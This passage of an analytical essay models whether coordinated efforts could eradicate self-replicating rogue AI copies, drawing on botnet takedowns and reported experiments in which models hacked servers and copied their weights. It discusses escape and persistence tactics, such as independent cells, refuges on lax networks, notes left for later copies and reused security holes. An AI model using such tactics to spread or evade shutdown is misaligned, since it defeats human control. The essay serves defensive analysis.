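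Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 copies are in places where their numbers halve every three days, and the other 500 are in a refuge where they double every 30 days. After 30 days, about nine of the 9,500 are left and the refuge has grown to 1,000, so the total is about 1,010. After about 130 days, the refuge alone holds 10,000.

The total falls by 91 percent, to a low of about 890 on day 21. Somebody would probably announce around then that the operation had worked. After that the total rises, even though copies outside the refuge are still disappearing.

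The table varies the growth rate in the refuge and keeps everything else the same.

| Copies in the refuge | Total after 30 days | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Double every 10 days | 4,010 | The refuge holds 10,000 after 43 days |
| Double every 30 days | 1,010 | The refuge holds 10,000 after 130 days |
| Double every 90 days | 640 | The refuge holds 10,000 after about 13 months |
| Stay at 500 | 510 | The refuge never grows or empties |
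| Halve every 30 days | 260 | The refuge falls below one copy after about nine months |

A place can serve as a refuge even if defenders there remove many of the copies. If the copies would double every five days when left alone but double only every 30 days in the refuge, defenders there are already removing about 11 percent of them daily. Removing 15 percent daily would instead halve the number every 30 days. A fairly small difference in effort therefore determines whether the population fully recovers within five months or is eradicated within nine.

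Slowing the population's growth in a refuge also helps, even if some copies remain there. If the population doubles every 90 days, defenders have more than a year to negotiate with a reluctant government or persuade a manufacturer to update its devices. They could achieve some of this slowdown without removing any copies, since closing security holes and cutting off payments both lower the growth rate r.

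The model leaves out several things that could change the result. One is that copies can move between countries. If ten new copies a day arrive from the refuge in territory where numbers halve every three days, about 43 copies will be running there at any time, so countries that have cleaned up have to keep removing copies.

Defenders may also remove a smaller share of the copies as the population grows. An automatic scan by a cloud company can check a million accounts about as easily as a thousand, but investigators who handle cases one at a time remove a fixed number a day. Whether they succeed then depends on how many copies there are at the start. If they can remove 1,000 copies a day and the copies would otherwise double every five days, removals match growth at about 7,200 copies. Investigators could eliminate a population of 5,000 in about nine days, but a population of 10,000 would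 still double in about eleven.

The equation omits some factors that would help the defenders. A real population runs short of suitable computers, so it can't grow exponentially for long, and a refuge with only five copies might disappear by chance if the devices' owners unplug them. The equation also omits factors that would help the AI. Copies may get better at surviving, and the equation treats a population of zero as permanent, although somebody with the weights could start again.

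### Emotet, LockBit and Endgame

Emotet, a botnet whose operators also served other criminal groups, is a good test of a concerted effort because police did so much of the job properly. Eurojust, the European Union's agency for judicial cooperation, reports in *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* that authorities gained control of Emotet's servers in January 2021, took the network down from the inside, and redirected the infected machines to police servers. Paganini's *Operation Reacharound* (2021) reports that eight countries took part and that investigators took over at least 700 servers.

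The FBI identified about 1.6 million computers infected with Emotet in the nine and a half months before the takedown. Just over 45,000 of them, or about 3 percent, were in the United States, according to ASIS International's *Global Law Enforcement Effort Takes Down EMOTET*, so American warrants alone would have left nearly all of the network untouched. Police replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with files that stopped infected computers from communicating with the botnet, and Ukrainian officers arrested two people.

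Emotet returned in November 2021, ten months later. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that the gang had set up new control servers and was relying on TrickBot's operators to infect the first machines for it. The botnet still seemed fairly small and wasn't yet sending spam.

TrickBot could help only because it had survived the American and Microsoft operations of autumn 2020, so an incomplete takedown helped to undo a much better one. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 TrickBot victims in 149 countries after the 2020 operations.

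Emotet's recovery shows that an empty network is weak evidence that a threat is gone. Its operators controlled hardly any machines for ten months, but some of the people who could rebuild it were still free. A rogue AI could similarly be rebuilt from a stored copy of its weights. A file on a disk doesn't have to connect to anything, so defenders can't count stored copies by watching the internet.

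LockBit recovered quickly from a police takedown, but it was weaker afterward. In February 2024, police from ten countries seized 34 servers and the website of LockBit, then the most prolific ransomware group. It had a new site within five days. But in May, Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation, reported that the number of active affiliates, the hackers who used LockBit's software for a share of the ransom, had fallen from 194 to 69, and that its monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 percent. LockBit was still active in September 2025, when it released a new version of its ransomware.

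In the model's terms, the police probably did more to lower LockBit's r than to raise s. The servers were easy to replace, but affiliates now had to wonder whether the police knew their names. Copies of an AI wouldn't leave a group because its reputation had suffered, so defenders would have to lower r by other means, such as patching devices.

Operation Endgame, the campaign against suppliers of criminal software, is the closest of the three to a sustained effort. Its first round, in May 2024, involved 13 countries and took down more than 100 servers. When police acted again a year later, Europol's list of targets still included Bumblebee and TrickBot, two malware families from the first round. The November 2025 round was even larger.

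Repeating takedowns is the right approach, but Endgame's schedule would be far too slow against software that copies itself. With six months between rounds, copies that doubled every 30 days would multiply 64-fold, so each round would have to remove more than 98 percent of them just to keep the population from growing. If copies doubled every five days, no realistic round could remove enough of them after a six-month gap, whereas weekly rounds would each need to remove about 62 percent.

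That is more work than any police force has done against cybercrime, but these operations had much less money and political backing than a government would give to a national emergency. So they don't prove that weekly rounds are impossible, though they do suggest that even a very good coordinated strike is unlikely to end the problem if it is done only once.

### An argument about separate cells

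A 2024 debate on an AI safety forum covered much of the disagreement about whether suppression would work. One participant expected rogue AIs to live on the fringes of society and didn't find them a very compelling danger. To stay relevant, this participant argued, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies do, while using far fewer computers and hiding from the police. The participant thought superintelligent AIs could manage that but models of roughly human ability probably couldn't. Another sceptic of the danger added that rogue copies would be easier to detect the more work they did.

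One participant countered that the copies could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells. If each cell arranged its own computers and security, finding one wouldn't lead investigators to the rest. The world had plenty of untracked chips, and a single cell would use too little electricity to stand out. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have often survived very expensive efforts to eliminate them.

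This participant, who also raised the point about countries with lax chip rules, claimed only that AIs of about human level might be hard to shut down completely. The argument did not depend on the AIs getting even 5 percent of the world's AI chips or causing a massive disaster.

The two sides disagree less than they first seem to, because one is mostly addressing whether the AIs would be dangerous and the other whether some of them would survive. Both could be right if a few hundred copies survived for years without ever posing much danger.

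Where they do conflict, a lot depends on whether the cells are independent. Suppose there are 100 cells and an operation has a 95 percent chance of finding each one. If the chances are independent, five cells will survive on average, and the probability of finding all 100 is only 0.6 percent. Even with a 99 percent chance per cell, the operation finds them all just 37 percent of the time.

Those figures would be far too pessimistic if the cells made the same mistakes. Copies with the same weights may choose similar hosting companies, write similar code or fall for the same trap, so a clue from one cell could expose most of the others. Human insurgents differ more from each other. But OpenAI's agents in July made different choices in the same situation, so investigators couldn't count on uniform behaviour.

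The sceptics' point about keeping pace with the AI companies matters more for influence than for survival. If developers keep publishing better open-weight models, a small population could become more capable while it waits by switching to them, without inventing anything itself. Another participant estimated that powerful AIs at large might make a serious international attempt to slow AI development 20 percent less likely to work. Though a guess, this is a reason to care about a remnant that does little damage by itself.

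### What the replication experiments measured

In 2024 there was very little experimental evidence for this argument. Three experiments published since May 2026 give some idea of how fast copies might spread, though all three made spreading easier than it would be outside a laboratory.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes an experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities. Each agent had to break into a server and install a working AI model on it. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, or 6 percent. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, succeeded in 16 percent, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36, or 81 percent. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused. With refusals included, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 73 percent.

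A higher success rate could make the population grow much faster. If each copy makes one attempt a day to replicate and never runs out of suitable targets, the population doubles every 12 days at a success rate of 6 percent, and defenders can hold it level by removing about 6 percent of the copies daily. At 81 percent, it doubles in a little over a day, and defenders have to remove about 45 percent daily.

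But the researchers provided a suitable target. They told the agent which server to attack, and each server had no defences and one easy flaw that the researchers had planted. The Claude models also couldn't copy themselves, because they had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba instead. Palisade's researchers think the main obstacle in the real world would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with powerful enough chips, but they didn't test this.

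The open-weight models did copy their own weights. The best, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in a third of its attempts, excluding refusals. In a separate demonstration, it spread through a chain of servers on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. On three servers with different flaws, a larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 percent of attempts on the first, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. Later copies may therefore spread more slowly than the success rate on the first server suggests.

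The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which Palisade extrapolates the models' spread from such results. The simulator can't supply the missing evidence about real targets. The experiment also measured whether the models could copy themselves when told to, which is little evidence of whether they would try on their own.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" (Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). He thought the results would be much less scary at a real company with even medium-level monitoring, because moving 100 gigabytes of weights to every newly hacked machine would be very noticeable. Palisade's researchers reply, in effect, that large transfers are routine at companies that work with AI. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes,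 whereas they cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion. O'Reilly is probably right about well-run companies, but a rogue AI population would do best on the networks of badly run ones.

The second experiment tested a worm on a whole network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype built by a team led from the University of Toronto. The team released it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on a single data-centre chip, and it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 percent of the network. Individual break-in attempts succeeded only 44 percent of the time, but different copies kept trying the same machine.

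Every machine had at least one exploitable flaw, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. The researchers also gave the worm purpose-built tools for installing itself. But they left out features that would have helped it hide, so a criminal's version might last longer.

The number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off. This fits badly with the equation, because copies that each reproduce at a constant rate should multiply exponentially. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show exponential growth. But if copies in the wild also interfered with each other or kept attacking the same targets, forecasts based on a constant doubling time would overestimate their growth.

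In the third experiment, Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic planted a worm on one of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. In a test of the setup step, small models could leave notes for later copies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that their success rate rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones. So r might rise over time even if the models' weights never change.

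Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, correctly objected that the researchers' own software had started the agents, that the agents had explicit orders to spread, and that the target machines required no password. As Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Zhou and Freeman themselves call the results an upper bound and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's objection is a good reason not to read four out of five as a forecast, but it gives less reason for confidence about cheap devices, since many of them are badly secured.

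### Scarce chips and cheap devices

The best argument that a concerted effort would succeed is that capable AI needs a lot of hardware. Nolan writes that some of the strongest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters and have to run in data centres. A rough calculation from the 2024 forum debate suggests that a 10-terabyte model would need about 20 servers with eight high-end chips each. At the rental prices Palisade's researchers give, those 160 chips would cost between $3.5 million and $5.6 million a year.

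A hosting company would find it hard to overlook a customer of that size, and there are few enough suppliers that governments could ask all of the large ones to check who is renting. If a rogue population consisted of the strongest secret models, s would probably exceed r in most of the places where it could run.

Cheap devices are much harder to police, but they are very slow. Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. According to Saxton, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would take 43 minutes.

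By the forum estimate, the 20 servers might produce 15,000 tokens a second. Matching that would take about 580,000 TV boxes, and they would be running a much weaker model. If defenders drove a rogue population off the good chips, it could survive on such devices but couldn't do much thinking.

Slow thinking would also slow its growth. If working out how to break into one new box took 200,000 tokens, an invented number, the group of 15 would need six days for it. Doubling to 30 boxes would take about three months if it worked out each break-in from scratch. It could grow much faster by reusing one security hole, but then it would behave like an ordinary worm, and closing that hole would stop much of its growth. Zhou and Freeman's doubling time of days seems to require either a good deal of reuse or a smaller, faster model.

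Smaller models are less reliable. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that runs his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This is an anecdote about a very small model, but such errors matter for a replicator because it has to get many steps right in a row.

The hardest case for defenders is probably between these extremes. Palisade's 27-billion-parameter Qwen model runs on one data-centre chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and the researchers think it would also fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. A population using such models could hide among the machines of ordinary customers or gamers and still hack. Only a small fraction of internet-reachable servers have suitable chips today, but that fraction is growing and capable models are getting smaller.

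Even then, the machines with good chips would be a weak point. In the Toronto network, only five of the 33 machines were set up as having such chips, and weaker machines send their questions to copies on stronger ones. Guan and colleagues correctly stress that removing any single machine doesn't stop the worm, but removing all five would leave the copies on the other 28 unable to reason unless they could reach a chip elsewhere. Defenders would therefore probably achieve far more by removing the copies on machines with good chips than by removing the same number at random.

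Competition for chips may also help suppress rogue AIs. In *Import AI 467*, Clark relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that computing will become more expensive as AI improves. Patel reckons that a chip able to do a human software engineer's work should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times its current price. Rogue copies as good as everyone else's AI could earn enough to pay that, but copies of an older or smaller model would be outbid.

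A participant in a more recent forum discussion similarly argued that someone who had the language model GPT-3 in 2011 could have become rich, but a business built on it today would quickly lose to competitors with better models. Copies that steal their computing would again be less affected by this competition, although owners of chips worth $250,000 a year would presumably guard them better.

### Defenders with AI

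Defenders can use AI too, and they have more chips and usually better models. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their prototype to find and patch vulnerable machines before a hostile worm reaches them. Clark imagines AI agents that run on the internet and attack hostile ones, like white blood cells. Vermeer's hunter/killer program was a more extreme version of the same idea.

Defensive AI could change the balance a great deal on a network whose owner cooperates. An AI that checks every machine each hour could find a copy before it reproduced, and one company can decide to run those checks on millions of machines. AI can also speed up investigations, as it did for Hugging Face in July.

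But finding a flaw is often easier than getting the fix installed. A patch for the flaw that the WannaCry and NotPetya worms used in 2017 had been available for months before either appeared, and NotPetya still caused more than $10 billion in damage. In the Toronto experiment, the AI worm read published instructions and gained full control in 61 percent of its attempts on machines whose flaws had become public only after its model's training ended. Owners who take months to install updates would be exposed for most of that time.

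The organisations with the most to lose aren't always quick to adopt defences either. Regional utilities and hospitals have long struggled to keep up with basic security advice, and a better tool doesn't help if nobody has time to install it. Guan and colleagues also recommend isolating parts of a network from each other, a known method that many organisations have yet to adopt.

There may be a few years to improve on this, though probably fewer than some forecasts suggest. A March 2026 extrapolation, based on trends in which abilities doubled every seven or eight months, estimated that AI systems could run sophisticated hacking campaigns for months without human help by around 2028 to 2030. Palisade's researchers cite a newer estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months, which would bring the date forward. The people who made the extrapolation didn't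 expect the earliest such systems to sustain themselves outside human control, and they described the available countermeasures as unvalidated starting points.

Permission is likely to be a bigger obstacle than technology on neglected home devices. A defender's AI could often enter a TV box through the same security hole that the rogue copy used, but the defender would need the legal right to do so in every country where the boxes are, and a way to close the hole without breaking the device. If the manufacturer no longer issues updates, replacing the box may be the surest fix, but an owner whose television still works has little reason to buy a new box.
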